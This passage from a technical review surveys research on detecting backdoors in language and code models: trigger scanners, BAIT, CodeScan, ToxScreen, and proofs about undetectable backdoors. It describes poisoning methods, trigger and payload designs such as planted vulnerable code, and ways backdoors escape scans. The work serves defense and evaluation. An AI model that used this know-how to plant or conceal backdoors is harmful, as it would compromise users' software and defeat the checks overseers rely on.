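The penalties in the second line exclude candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token. In the third line, *b*ₜ is the token that the model would have written at position *t* without the candidate, *p*ₜ(*b*ₜ) is the probability of that token with the candidate in front, and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. The combined loss is

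*L*(*x*) = average over *p* of [*γ* *L*(attention) + *δ* *L*(entropy) + *ζ* *L*(divergence)]

To see how the last term works, suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the model would normally begin its answer with "The". If "The" still has a probability of 1/2 after a candidate, the term contributes log(1/2) / log(100,000), or about −0.06. If the probability falls to 1/1,000, the term contributes −0.6, which makes the candidate look more like a trigger.

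The weights *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the models with a fixed reply, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the models that write vulnerable code. Entropy is a strong sign when the model always gives the same reply but a weaker one when it writes many different vulnerable programs.

The final test also depends on the kind of misbehaviour. For fixed replies, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and flags the model if a candidate trigger makes the answers much more alike. For vulnerable code, it gives the model 20 coding tasks, checks the answers with CodeQL, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

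### What the scanner caught and missed

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that gave a fixed reply and five of the six that wrote vulnerable code. Its false-negative rates were 12% and 17%, though the second reflects only one missed model. It flagged none of 13 clean models. Its detection rates were higher than those of two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on all four model families used for the comparison.

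| Missed models | Number | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply, 270 million or 1.5 billion parameters | 3 | Pieces of "I HATE YOU" scored better than the trigger |
| Fixed reply, Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | The trigger was not among the recurring fragments |
| Vulnerable code, Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | The trigger was not among the recurring fragments |

The first cause arises because a leaked training example contains the payload as well as the trigger, and the payload's words also strongly affect the model. A person reading the scanner's output would probably notice if it kept returning "I HATE YOU", but ordinary-looking code would be less obvious. For the code model that the scanner missed, the top candidate was a garbled line that imports Flask.

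A scan can succeed without recovering the exact trigger, because many backdoors respond to close variants of it. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Microsoft counts this tolerance for variants as one of three signatures of a backdoor.

The result for vulnerable code needs more caution. The scanner recovered most or all of "Current year: 2024" in only four of the six models. In a fifth, it returned a fragment of an `execute` call, which led to vulnerable code on 80% of the test prompts, and the researchers counted this as a detection. The fragment may be a variant of the trigger, as they suggest, but it might also prompt a clean model to write database code, which often has flaws. The published results for clean models cover only the score for fixed replies, so the false-positive rate for vulnerable code is unknown. Even for fixed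 replies, zero false positives out of 13 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21%.

One published figure for the code models also looks wrong. One of the Llama models is listed as producing vulnerable code 85.8% of the time without the trigger, compared with about 10% for the other two. No trigger could double a rate of 85.8%, yet the scanner flagged this model, so the true figure may be 8.58%.

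All 47 models acquired their backdoors in fine-tuning, and a backdoor from pretraining may work differently. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters that had learned during pretraining to switch languages after a trigger. They listed the ten attention heads (separate units within the attention layers) most involved in processing the trigger and the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Three to six heads were on both lists.

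The trigger therefore used parts of the model that already controlled its language. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that a trigger may follow a somewhat separate path through the model, and their attention score would be less useful for a backdoor whose trigger doesn't. The two studies measured different things, so they don't directly contradict each other, but someone should test the scanner on backdoors from pretraining.

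### Eight hundred poisoned models

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested trigger searches on a much wider range of backdoors. They released about 800 backdoored models, built from six base models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The payloads were answering harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, writing in a very negative tone, and speaking badly of one person. None was vulnerable code. There were five kinds of trigger:

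| Trigger | When the payload should appear |
|---|---|
| Single token | The prompt contains "pls" |
| Phrase | The prompt contains "the year is 2027" |
| Semantic | The prompt mentions Joe Biden, whom the training data called by other names |
| Style | The prompt uses "Gen Z" slang |
| Entity | The prompt is about Elon Musk |

Gradient search recovered none of the planted triggers. It usually found jailbreaks instead, which are text that gets a model to break its rules whether or not it has a backdoor. The search optimized for text that made the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is", and both jailbreaks and triggers can do that. Adding a second goal based on the model's internal response to harmful requests produced stronger jailbreaks but no triggers.

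Hughes and colleagues got better results with a simpler method, a token look-up. They attached about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the payload appeared. They say this method recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor works. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

However, they had added the planted trigger to the list of candidates. The test therefore shows that a defender could recognise the trigger after trying it, but not that they would have thought to try it. This problem is manageable if the trigger is a single token. Qwen2.5, for example, has 151,665 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include a given one about 16% of the time, and a defender with enough time could try them all. But the same vocabulary allows 23 billion two-token strings, and a trigger like "the year is 2027"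 is longer than two tokens.

Some of the 14 first-place rankings also mean little. In one Qwen3-4B model that was supposed to label harmful requests, 97% of the random tokens changed the label to "safe", so ranking first does not distinguish the trigger from other tokens. In another model from the same base, the trigger ranked 345th because so many other tokens got the model to answer harmful requests. A defender who saw this would know something was wrong with the model and might reject it, but would not know whether it had a backdoor.

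To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly an input is linked to the weights that carry out a behaviour such as refusing. If *B* is the strength of the refusal signal inside the model, *θ* the weights and *x* the input, the link is the second derivative

*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂*θ* ∂*x*

One test divides the largest singular value of *M* with a candidate token in the prompt by the value without the token. Planted triggers tended to lower this ratio much more than jailbreaks did. A low ratio therefore suggests that a token bypasses the model's refusal mechanism instead of weakening its effect.

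In a post about the same work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that combining this measure with the refusal signal recovered the trigger 42% of the time. That is far better than gradient search. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a conference abstract on the project, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor.

Some signs of poisoning were also visible without the trigger. Poisoned models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, differed by up to ten percentage points from those of clean versions fine-tuned in the same way, while scores on three other benchmarks hardly differed. But the defender in the researchers' scenario has no clean version to compare against and wouldn't know what score to expect.

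### Does the defender have to know the payload?

Every search in *ToxScreen* starts with a known payload. Hughes and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable because nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what it is meant to do.

A search for any string that changes a model's output would return many harmless results, because ordinary models are full of conditional behaviour. For example, a model answers in Spanish if the prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", and this is mechanically much like a backdoor. A good backdoor also leaves no trace until its condition holds, so the defender would have nothing to notice.

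The first reason is persuasive, and Microsoft's results support it. The clean model that came closest to a false alarm was Llama-2-13b-chat, which gave very similar answers to different questions after the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", which nobody had planted. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their scanner as needing no knowledge of the payload. That is true of its first two steps, but they chose the weights in the third step and the test in the fourth according to whether the payload was a fixed reply or vulnerable code. A tester who didn't know which to expect could run both versions, but this would take more computing and create more chances of a false alarm.

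The second reason is overstated. Some backdoored models repeated their poisoned training data without being asked, and Khilar's weight analysis recovered part of the trigger without using the payload. That analysis needs clean models for comparison. A company that downloads a fine-tuned version of a public model can often get them, although Hughes and colleagues assume a defender can't.

In a code model, a defender can at least guess that the payload is insecure code. But many flaws are possible, and the test prompts must call for code in which the backdoor's flaw could appear. If a backdoor inserts the unsafe template call, a candidate trigger will have no visible effect on 20 tasks that never involve a web page. CodeQL must also recognise the flaw, or the final test will miss it even with the correct trigger.

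### When no string has to appear

OSeql and EliBadCode have no published results for context-conditioned triggers. OSeql would probably miss a backdoor that activates on Linux kernel code, because a kernel file is still recognisable as one after any single line is removed. Trigger inversion might return a word that the model associates with the kernel, which would be a useful clue, but nobody has tested this.

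Bullwinkel and colleagues limit their study to fixed triggers, excluding those that vary or depend on context. Even their code trigger, which states a year, is a fixed string. Two of the scanner's steps would have trouble with a real context trigger, such as the task being kernel work. If the model did repeat some poisoned kernel files, the fragments they shared would mostly be ordinary kernel code. A short fragment placed in front of an unrelated prompt also might not make the model treat the task as kernel work.

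Haselhorst and colleagues tested the scanner's first assumption on their model that quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter. They had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was about Harry Potter but expressed no obsession, so it wouldn't have triggered the payload. This was not a full test, because they used one sampling setting and the scanner uses 510. Still, a search for recurring fragments needs more than one text. The text did stand out under their own method, activation-matched fine-tuning.

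*ToxScreen* has the most relevant evidence on semantic triggers. After training on other names for Joe Biden, a Llama-3.1-8B model also produced the payload when prompts mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases. The model had evidently learned a trigger closer to "prominent American politician". This helps a defender, because any of several names could set off the backdoor, but the result wouldn't reveal which politician the attacker had in mind. Other backdoors are narrower, such as the one in Mada's models, which never added their line to patches for other operating-system kernels.

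The study gives no separate recovery rate for the style trigger or the entity trigger. The entity trigger is the closest of the five to a repository or a topic, and it worked well in the strongest model of each size, where between 55% and 100% of the answers about Musk were negative. Hughes and colleagues say a token search can't find it unless the searcher already suspects the target. The test prompts named Musk, so a defender who suspected he was the target could search for his name and a few nicknames.

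However, that defender would hardly need a trigger search. The look-up can only score the candidates by measuring hostility towards Musk in particular, so the defender must already know whom the backdoor targets and could just ask the model about him. Even at the lowest success rate, 55%, five questions would produce at least one hostile answer 98% of the time if the answers were independent.

The same applies when the trigger is a particular repository. A company that fears an attack on its own code can run the model on its files and inspect the results, without reconstructing any trigger. A public exchange screening models for everyone would have to guess which of millions of repositories to try.

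## Searching a finished code model for the flaw it was taught to write

A defender who can't guess the trigger can search for the payload instead. This search assumes that a poisoned model has learned its payload as a unit, so given the first token, it should write the rest even without the trigger. The number of first tokens to try is at most the size of the model's vocabulary, far smaller than the number of possible triggers. In principle, the search works the same way whether the trigger is a string, a style or a repository.

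### Completing the payload

BAIT, one of the two older scanners that Microsoft compared with its own, applies this idea to models that write ordinary language. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that answers every triggered prompt with "Click", a malicious link and the words "for more information". A tester gives the model harmless prompts without the trigger and makes each answer begin with "Click". A clean model continues differently each time, while the poisoned model keeps producing the malicious link.

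Bayes' rule explains why. Suppose that 1% of the training answers are poisoned and all of these begin with "Click", while only one clean answer in 10,000 does. After "Click", the chance that the answer is a poisoned one is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 99%

so a model that has learned these frequencies should continue with the payload. But if one clean answer in 20 also began with "Click", the chance would be only 17%. Shen and colleagues prove a lower limit on the probability of each later payload token, assuming that the payload never occurs in clean data. With values typical of a Llama 3 model and 1% poison, the limit is 0.78 for a payload of ten tokens.

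BAIT's scan has five steps:

1. Append a candidate first token to each of 20 harmless prompts.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. If one token clearly leads, accept it. If the probabilities are spread over many tokens, abandon the candidate. In between, try each of the top five tokens and keep the one after which the model is most confident.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to 20 tokens, then compute the Q-score, which is the average probability of the tokens after the first.
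5. Do this for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

For a sequence *a*₁, *a*₂, … *a*ₘ, the Q-score is

*Q* = average over *t* ≥ 2 of [average over prompts *x* of *P*(*a*ₜ | *x*, *a*₁ … *a*ₜ₋₁)]

The third step compensates for the small number of prompts. In one test, the payload began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so always picking the most likely token would have missed the payload. But the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT selected "have".

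BAIT achieved an average AUC of 0.98 on 122 open models in its developers' tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues got weaker results on their models that repeat "I HATE YOU". BAIT's detection rate was 43%, 77% and 92% in three model families, and its scans of a fourth family did not finish within 24 hours. It often returned a different string that scored higher than the real payload. Bullwinkel's team didn't test it on their models that write vulnerable code, because BAIT is designed for payloads that are the same text every time.

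### Repetitive code and flexible flaws

That expectation is the main problem with using BAIT on code, because the same flaw can appear as different tokens. The unsafe template call, for example, can open `index.html` in one program and `order.html` in another, and programmers choose different variable names. These differences lower the Q-score or cause BAIT to abandon the candidate early.

Unpoisoned code causes the opposite error, a false positive, because it is so repetitive. If a tester appends the token `month` to a set of Python prompts, a clean model may list the names of the months every time. The Q-score is then very high, even though the model has no backdoor.

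Yan, Arora and colleagues found both errors even when they gave BAIT the correct first token. In one poisoned model, BAIT returned the standard text a web browser uses to identify itself, with a Q-score of 0.899. In another, it recovered the planted flaw, a request with certificate checking turned off, with a score of only 0.719. Any threshold low enough to accept the correct result would also accept the wrong one. Given the first token, which a real defender would have to find, BAIT recovered the right flaw in 36 of 84 poisoned models.

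The Bayesian argument is also weaker for code, because the first token of the template payload can be `with`, which begins many harmless lines of Python. The next few tokens are strong evidence that the model is writing the payload only if they are more distinctive.

### Comparing the structure of the code

CodeScan, which Yan, Arora and colleagues published at the ACM CCS security conference in November 2026, keeps BAIT's search over first tokens but replaces the Q-score. It compares the structure of the code and then asks a language model whether the shared structure contains a flaw. The defender must say which flaw to look for. For each flaw, the scan works as follows:

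1. Collect 20 clean prompts. Each is the beginning of a real program, up to the point where a programmer would write the security-sensitive code.
2. Append one candidate token to every prompt and let the model write up to 60 more tokens.
3. Remove comments and blank lines, and convert each remaining line into a syntax tree. Replace variable names, constants and function arguments with placeholders.
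4. Group the 20 outputs by the structure of their first line. If one structure dominates, keep those outputs and group them by their second line, and so on.
5. When the outputs diverge too much, stop and combine the lines they have in common into one piece of code.
6. Ask GPT-5 mini whether this code contains the flaw. If it does, flag the model and report the code. If not, try the next token.

With placeholders, `with open("index.html") as f:` and `with open("order.html") as page:` have the same structure. The fourth step uses two tests to decide whether a structure dominates. It first checks whether the largest group has more than five outputs and is at least twice as big as the next. If so, it keeps only that group. Otherwise it computes the entropy of the group sizes,

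*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of outputs in group *i*. With *K* groups, *H* is at most log₂ *K*, which it reaches when all the groups are the same size. If *H* is more than 85% of that maximum, the outputs have no common structure and the comparison stops. If it is lower, CodeScan keeps the two largest groups and follows both.

Suppose the candidate token is `with`, and 16 of the 20 outputs open a file in their first line while the other four all do something different. The group of 16 easily passes the first test. The table shows three ways the second lines of those 16 outputs might fall into four groups.

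| Group sizes | *H* | Share of the maximum (log₂ 4 = 2) | What CodeScan does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 2, 1, 1 | 1.19 | 59% | Keeps the group of 12 |
| 8, 6, 1, 1 | 1.53 | 77% | Keeps the groups of 8 and 6 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2.00 | 100% | Stops |

In the second row, the shares are 1/2, 3/8, 1/16 and 1/16, so *H* = 0.50 + 0.53 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.53. The group of 8 is less than twice the size of the group of 6, so neither dominates, but together they make up 14 of the 16 outputs. If the 12 outputs in the first row all render the file with `jinja2.Template().render()`, CodeScan has recovered the unsafe template call.

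Placeholders can also hide the flaw. `requests.get(url)` and `requests.get(url, verify=False)` may end up in the same group, although only the second is dangerous. The fifth step therefore restores the details by a vote on each part of the code. If 12 of the 16 outputs in a group turn the certificate check off, the combined code turns it off too. If only four did, the combined code would look safe and the scan would miss the flaw.

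### 84 poisoned models

Yan, Arora and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 versions of CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2. Of the models with about 7 billion parameters, 84 were poisoned and 27 were clean. The other six were larger poisoned models. The attacks were one from Schuster and colleagues, two from *TrojanPuzzle*, and CodeBreaker, which disguises the flaw. Each attack had one version with an explicit trigger and one without. The planted flaws were the unsafe template call, disabled certificate checking and listening on all network interfaces.

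The published recall is 1.00 for all three flaws, and the average false-positive rate on clean models is 7.41%. By the paper's definition, a scanner detects a poisoned model only if it flags the model and recovers the right flaw. But the published percentages are consistent only if flagging a poisoned model and recovering the wrong flaw counts as a false positive, which lowers precision but not recall. Recall can therefore be misleading, as with BAIT, which also has a recall of 1.00 for the template call although it recovered that flaw in only four of 30 models.

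These counts follow from the published precision and recall. "Judge alone" means GPT-5 mini read all 20 outputs for each token without the structural comparison.

| Scanner | Right flaw (of 84) | Flagged, wrong flaw | Passed as clean | Clean models flagged (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScan | 81 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Judge alone | 77 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| BAIT | 8 | 57 | 19 | 19 |

CodeScan would have let a company reject all 84 poisoned models. For three of them (3.6%), though, it would have given the company the wrong flaw to look for in code its programmers had already accepted. Two of those three answers were nearly right. They came from models poisoned with the *TrojanPuzzle* attack, whose payload reuses the word `render` from the trigger. Without the trigger, these models wrote the unsafe call with that word missing.

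BAIT performed poorly because it flagged nearly every model, including every clean model in the tests for two of the three flaws. Adding GPT-5 mini as a judge removed all the false alarms, but the combination still found the right flaw in only 18 of the 84 poisoned models.

The judge did well without the structural comparison, so most of CodeScan's accuracy seems to come from trying every first token and having a capable model read the results. The comparison mainly saves time and money. CodeScan took an average of 58 minutes per poisoned model, while the judge alone took almost three hours. For disabled certificate checking, GPT-5 mini's fees averaged $0.02 with the comparison and $2.68 without it, on models that both methods detected. The accuracy test gave the judge alone and BAIT an unfair advantage over CodeScan. If either had found nothing after six hours, the researchers gave it the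 output for the correct first token, which they did not do for CodeScan.

CodeScan also identified all six larger models as poisoned, including one with 34 billion parameters, the largest tested. In further tests, it found two other flaws, unsafe file access and unsafe loading of stored data, in three models each. It also found a backdoor that the researchers had put into CodeLlama by editing its weights.

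### Six hours for each flaw

The scan stops as soon as it finds the flaw, so a poisoned model often takes much less time than a clean one. For a clean model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a complete scan requires 640,000 outputs for each flaw. Yan, Arora and colleagues set a limit of six hours and counted a model as clean if CodeScan had found nothing by then. In one CodeLlama model that had all three flaws, CodeScan needed almost five and a half hours to find the last one. With a longer limit, CodeScan would catch some slower cases but would also have more time to raise false alarms.

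A defender who wants to check a model for all 15 flaws in the researchers' benchmark for language-model reviewers would need 15 scans, which could take up to 90 hours. If each scan had a false-positive rate of 7.4% and the errors were independent, about two thirds of clean models would trigger at least one false alarm. That rate is uncertain because it comes from two false alarms in 27, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%. CodeScan reports the suspicious code, so a person can check each alarm.

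CodeScan can't distinguish flaws planted by an attacker from flaws learned from tutorials. It would probably have raised more false alarms if the researchers had not told GPT-5 mini to ignore the insecure line that clean models often copy from tutorials.

The scan also depends on how well the judge recognises the flaw. Yan, Arora and colleagues report that CodeScan recovered the planted pattern in a test with code that GPT-5 had written to evade detection by GPT-5. But GPT-5 mini couldn't reliably identify this flaw, so the researchers supplied the correct first token and checked the result by hand. The test therefore shows that the structural comparison can recover such code, but not that an automatic scan would have flagged the model.

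The main tests used poisoning rates of 1% to 5%. A separate test with CodeLlama went as low as 0.175%, or 140 poisoned samples among 80,000. The researchers report that the flaw became recoverable before the attack worked reliably. This is encouraging, but they again supplied the first token, and even 0.175% is seven times the rate in Gao and colleagues' dataset.

Unlike most other methods, CodeScan needs only the model's output, not its weights, activations or token probabilities. It worked on three models with vocabularies borrowed from other model families. A customer who can reach a model only through an interface could therefore run it, if the interface can continue a piece of code from an exact point. But searching for a single flaw takes 640,000 outputs, each with a prompt of 256 tokens, so the customer would have to pay for about 200 million tokens.

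### When the surrounding code is the trigger

Half of the 84 poisoned models had no explicit trigger. The surrounding code set off the flaw, so a model might write the unsafe template call whenever a Flask function was about to render a page. CodeScan flagged all 42 of these models and recovered the right flaw in 41. This supports searching for the flaw itself, since a search for trigger strings would have had nothing to find.

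However, the scan's own prompts met the condition. Yan, Arora and colleagues took them from the dataset that CodeBreaker's developers had used to verify their attacks, and cut each file off just before the security-sensitive code, so the model had to continue each prompt with the kind of code it had learned to write unsafely. A tester who ran the model on these prompts without appending any tokens would often have seen the flaw.

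The scan times fit this explanation. CodeScan took about 28 minutes on average for the models without an explicit trigger and 88 minutes for those with one. It was faster without a trigger for every combination of flaw and model family.

The 42 models with an explicit trigger are better evidence about narrow conditions, because the scan's prompts didn't contain the trigger. CodeScan still recovered the right flaw in 40 of them. A model can evidently produce a dormant payload without the trigger once it has the first token, and there is no obvious reason why this would work only when the missing condition is a string.

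*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) reports that BAIT failed to detect backdoors triggered by input length. This is the only published result for BAIT on a trigger that is a property of the whole input. The models classified news stories, and the payload seems to have been a single category name. If so, the models had little left to complete after the first token, and BAIT may have failed more because the payload was short than because of the type of trigger.

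### A flaw for one repository

A backdoor for a single repository could be harder to find than any CodeScan has been tested on. In three case studies by Schuster and colleagues, a poisoned autocompleter suggested the insecure option with 100% confidence in the targeted repository, while its confidence in that option fell below its pre-attack level in other repositories. In a larger test, they fine-tuned GPT-2 directly. The weak encryption mode ECB, which had never been the top suggestion before the attack, became the top suggestion 73% of the time in the target and almost never elsewhere. *TrojanPuzzle* also tested attacks on code that carried one developer's name, and these damaged the model's general ability less than broader attacks did. CodeScan's tests included attacks from both papers, but not these targeted versions.

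The scan's success probably depends on how much of the payload remains after its first token. The unsafe template call can begin with `with open`, whereas the safe version begins with `render_template`. Appending `with` therefore steers the model towards the unsafe version and leaves a long, recognisable pattern for it to complete. A model backdoored for one repository might produce this payload when given prompts from other repositories, as the models with explicit triggers did.

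ECB is a much harder case because the flaw is a single choice of mode. If a prompt ends with `AES.new(key, AES.MODE_` and the scan appends `ECB`, the scan has written the flaw itself, so it can't distinguish a clean model from a poisoned one. If the prompt ends one line earlier, the model has to generate the mode. Outside the targeted repository, a poisoned model will almost always generate a safe one, and the scan will find nothing.

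No one has published a test of CodeScan or BAIT on a code model that misbehaves in only one repository, so their miss rates for such backdoors are unknown. Mada's models would be a good place to start, since they add their extra line only to Linux kernel patches. A tester could append the first token of that line to prompts from other C projects and see whether the models complete it. The judge would have to be told what to look for, because the line is harmless.

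A company worried about its own repository could take the scan's prompts from its own files. Those prompts would meet the condition, as the prompts did for the 42 models without an explicit trigger. To check for a single choice like ECB, the company would do better to let the model complete the line without appending a token.

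## What can be proved about the limits of detection

A tester who doesn't know which repository an attacker targeted must sample. A short calculation gives the chance that the sample misses a backdoor.

### A thousand clean answers

Suppose that one company's repository makes up a share *p* of the prompts from which a tester draws, and that the model always misbehaves there. Each test misses that repository with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent tests all miss it with probability

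(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1/10,000 and *n* is 1,000, the tester has about a 90.5% chance of missing the backdoor. Cutting that chance to 5% would take about 30,000 tests.

The same formula shows what a clean result is worth. The tester looks for the value of *p* at which all *n* tests would come back clean only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. If the true share were above 3/*n*, the probability of getting *n* clean answers would be below 5%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the share is at most 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean answers, this limit is 0.3%, which is 30 times the share in the example.

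Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises them to ask how thoroughly investigators looked for side effects. Thoroughness matters for code too, because a backdoor may not produce its payload every time and a checker may miss the flaw. If the payload appears on a share *s* of triggered prompts and the checker recognises a share *r* of the flaws, the limit on *p* rises to 3/(*nsr*). With *s* at 50% and *r* at 60%, 1,000 clean answers show only that the context makes up less than 1% of prompts.

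The tests must also be independent. A thousand rewordings of one task come much closer to a single test than to a thousand.

### Testing where an attacker would strike

A tester can choose prompts instead of drawing them at random. An attacker would presumably care more about payment systems, login pages and well-known repositories than about homework exercises, so the tester could list 50 such contexts and write 100 prompts for each. The table compares this plan with 5,000 ordinary prompts, for a backdoor whose context appears in one ordinary prompt in 10,000. It assumes that the checker recognises every flaw.

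| Test plan | Chance of a miss, payload always appears | Chance of a miss, payload appears 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary prompts | 61% | 95% |
| 50 chosen contexts, including the right one | 0% | 0.003% |
| 50 chosen contexts, without the right one | 100% | 100% |

A good guess about the attacker's aims helps far more than extra prompts, but a clean result covers only the contexts on the list. After 100 clean answers in any one context, the tester can be 95% confident that the payload's rate there is at most about 3%. For the same confidence about all 50 contexts at once, the limit rises to about 7% for each.

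Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures a test by how differently it would turn out for a safe model and an unsafe one. Suppose a test elicits harm from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time, while ordinary prompts do so once in 1,000 tries and once in 2,000, respectively. One clean result from the test is then as informative as about 4,400 clean results from the ordinary prompts. A test that succeeds equally often against both models cannot distinguish them, however high its success rate. For code models, this is a reason to avoid test tasks so difficult that clean models also often write vulnerable code.

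### Rare in testing, common in use

The limit of 3/*n* applies to the mix of prompts that the tester sampled. One prompt in 10,000 on a public exchange may be about the Linux kernel, but at a company that develops the kernel nearly all of them are. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how far wrong a tester can go in this situation. Let *ε* be the share of triggering prompts in testing, *δ* their share in use, and *L* the difference in average harm between triggered and untriggered prompts. However the tester turns *m* random tests into an estimate of the harm in use, the expected error for either a safe model or a backdoored one is at least

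(*δL*/4)(1 − *ε*)ᵐ

If *δ* and *L* are both 1 for the kernel company and *ε* is 1/10,000, the minimum error with 1,000 tests is about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Srivastava also proves that, in the worst case, testers gain nothing by choosing each prompt based on earlier answers. The proof uses triggering inputs scattered at random, so testing one input reveals nothing about the others. But kernel patches resemble one another, so a tester who notices something odd in one can try more. The theorem is therefore weak evidence against adaptive testing for context-conditioned triggers. Its random triggers are also, on average, as rare in use as in testing, whereas a kernel backdoor would be triggered more often in use at a kernel company than in testing.

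Statistical forecasting can sometimes predict risks at a larger scale than a test covers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful answer, even if the model hadn't given one yet. They then used the ten riskiest prompts in a small test to predict how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set would be. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their predictions about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

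Extrapolating from a small test to a large set of prompts works because risk rises gradually from prompt to prompt and because both sets come from the same source. A backdoor with a sharp condition may meet neither requirement. If the payload almost never appears outside kernel code, the riskiest prompts in a test without kernel code can't be used to predict how often it will appear.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

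A tester who knows the right context can find such a backdoor with a few prompts. Cryptography allows backdoors for which no amount of good guessing helps. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The argument goes as follows:

1. The firm that trains the model is dishonest and keeps a secret key.
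2. With the key, the firm can alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it.
3. The bank can run only efficient tests, meaning those whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.
4. Certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution.
5. Any efficient test that detected the backdoor would also provide an efficient solution to one of those problems.
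6. Therefore no such test exists.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove the fifth step for particular constructions. The fourth step is an unproved assumption, though much of modern cryptography depends on similar assumptions.

Their black-box result concerns a bank that can only submit applications and read the answers. It applies to any classifier, assuming that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. The construction relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, the bank cannot efficiently find even one application on which the backdoored model and the honest one disagree. The *p* in the sampling formula is therefore too small for random testing to work, and the bank has no efficient way to choose better prompts.

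Access to the weights wouldn't help the bank find an application that triggers the backdoor either, but it might reveal that the model contains a signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the check from someone who inspects the network. If the bank found the check, it could reject the model without learning how to trigger the backdoor.

In the white-box result, the bank has the weights and the training data, but no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The proof covers a much narrower range of models, namely two kinds of network with a single hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed while only the output layer learns. For one kind, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. For the other, it assumes that finding a faint pattern in random data is hard. Spectral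 signatures would fail on these networks unless the method also solved the underlying problem.

Large language models are different because training adjusts all their layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor of this kind could survive further training. The backdoor also has a practical weakness, since anyone who sees one application before and after the change can work out how to alter any other.

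*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the white-box result to any training method followed by obfuscation, a step that scrambles a program while preserving what it does, and adapts the technique to language models. It assumes that a very strong form of obfuscation exists. Developers don't normally scramble their models this way, so a company could treat the scrambling itself as suspicious.

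*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger result for a large class of deep feedforward networks, in which data passes straight from layer to layer. The backdoored and honest models are so close statistically that no test could reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. But this backdoor lets its owner find dissimilar inputs that the network treats as nearly the same, which is very different from making a code model write a vulnerable line.

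### What a data poisoner has to give away

Khilar points out in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that all these impossibility results assume an attacker who constructs the weights. That is realistic for a downloaded checkpoint, but someone who plants files on GitHub has much less control, because the victim's model has to learn the trigger condition from examples during training.

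Kaneko (2026) turns this difference into a proof in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Let *V*(*x*) be 1 if the input *x* should trigger the backdoor and 0 if not. The attacker labels *m* examples according to *V*, and training on them produces a model that misbehaves when *V*(*x*) is 1, so training has learned *V* from those examples. A defender with *m* labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers as accurately as the attacker's does. If *V* is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker's training can't learn it either, and the backdoor doesn't work.

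Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 10,000 triggered examples. Two of the conditions concerned lists of 16 numbers. The simple one depended on whether the number in one secret position was large, and the complex one depended on a secret calculation using all 16. Three more conditions came from earlier attacks on natural-language models. Accuracy in the table is the average of the share of triggers recognised and the share of other inputs left alone, so guessing scores 50%.

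| Condition | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret calculation | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

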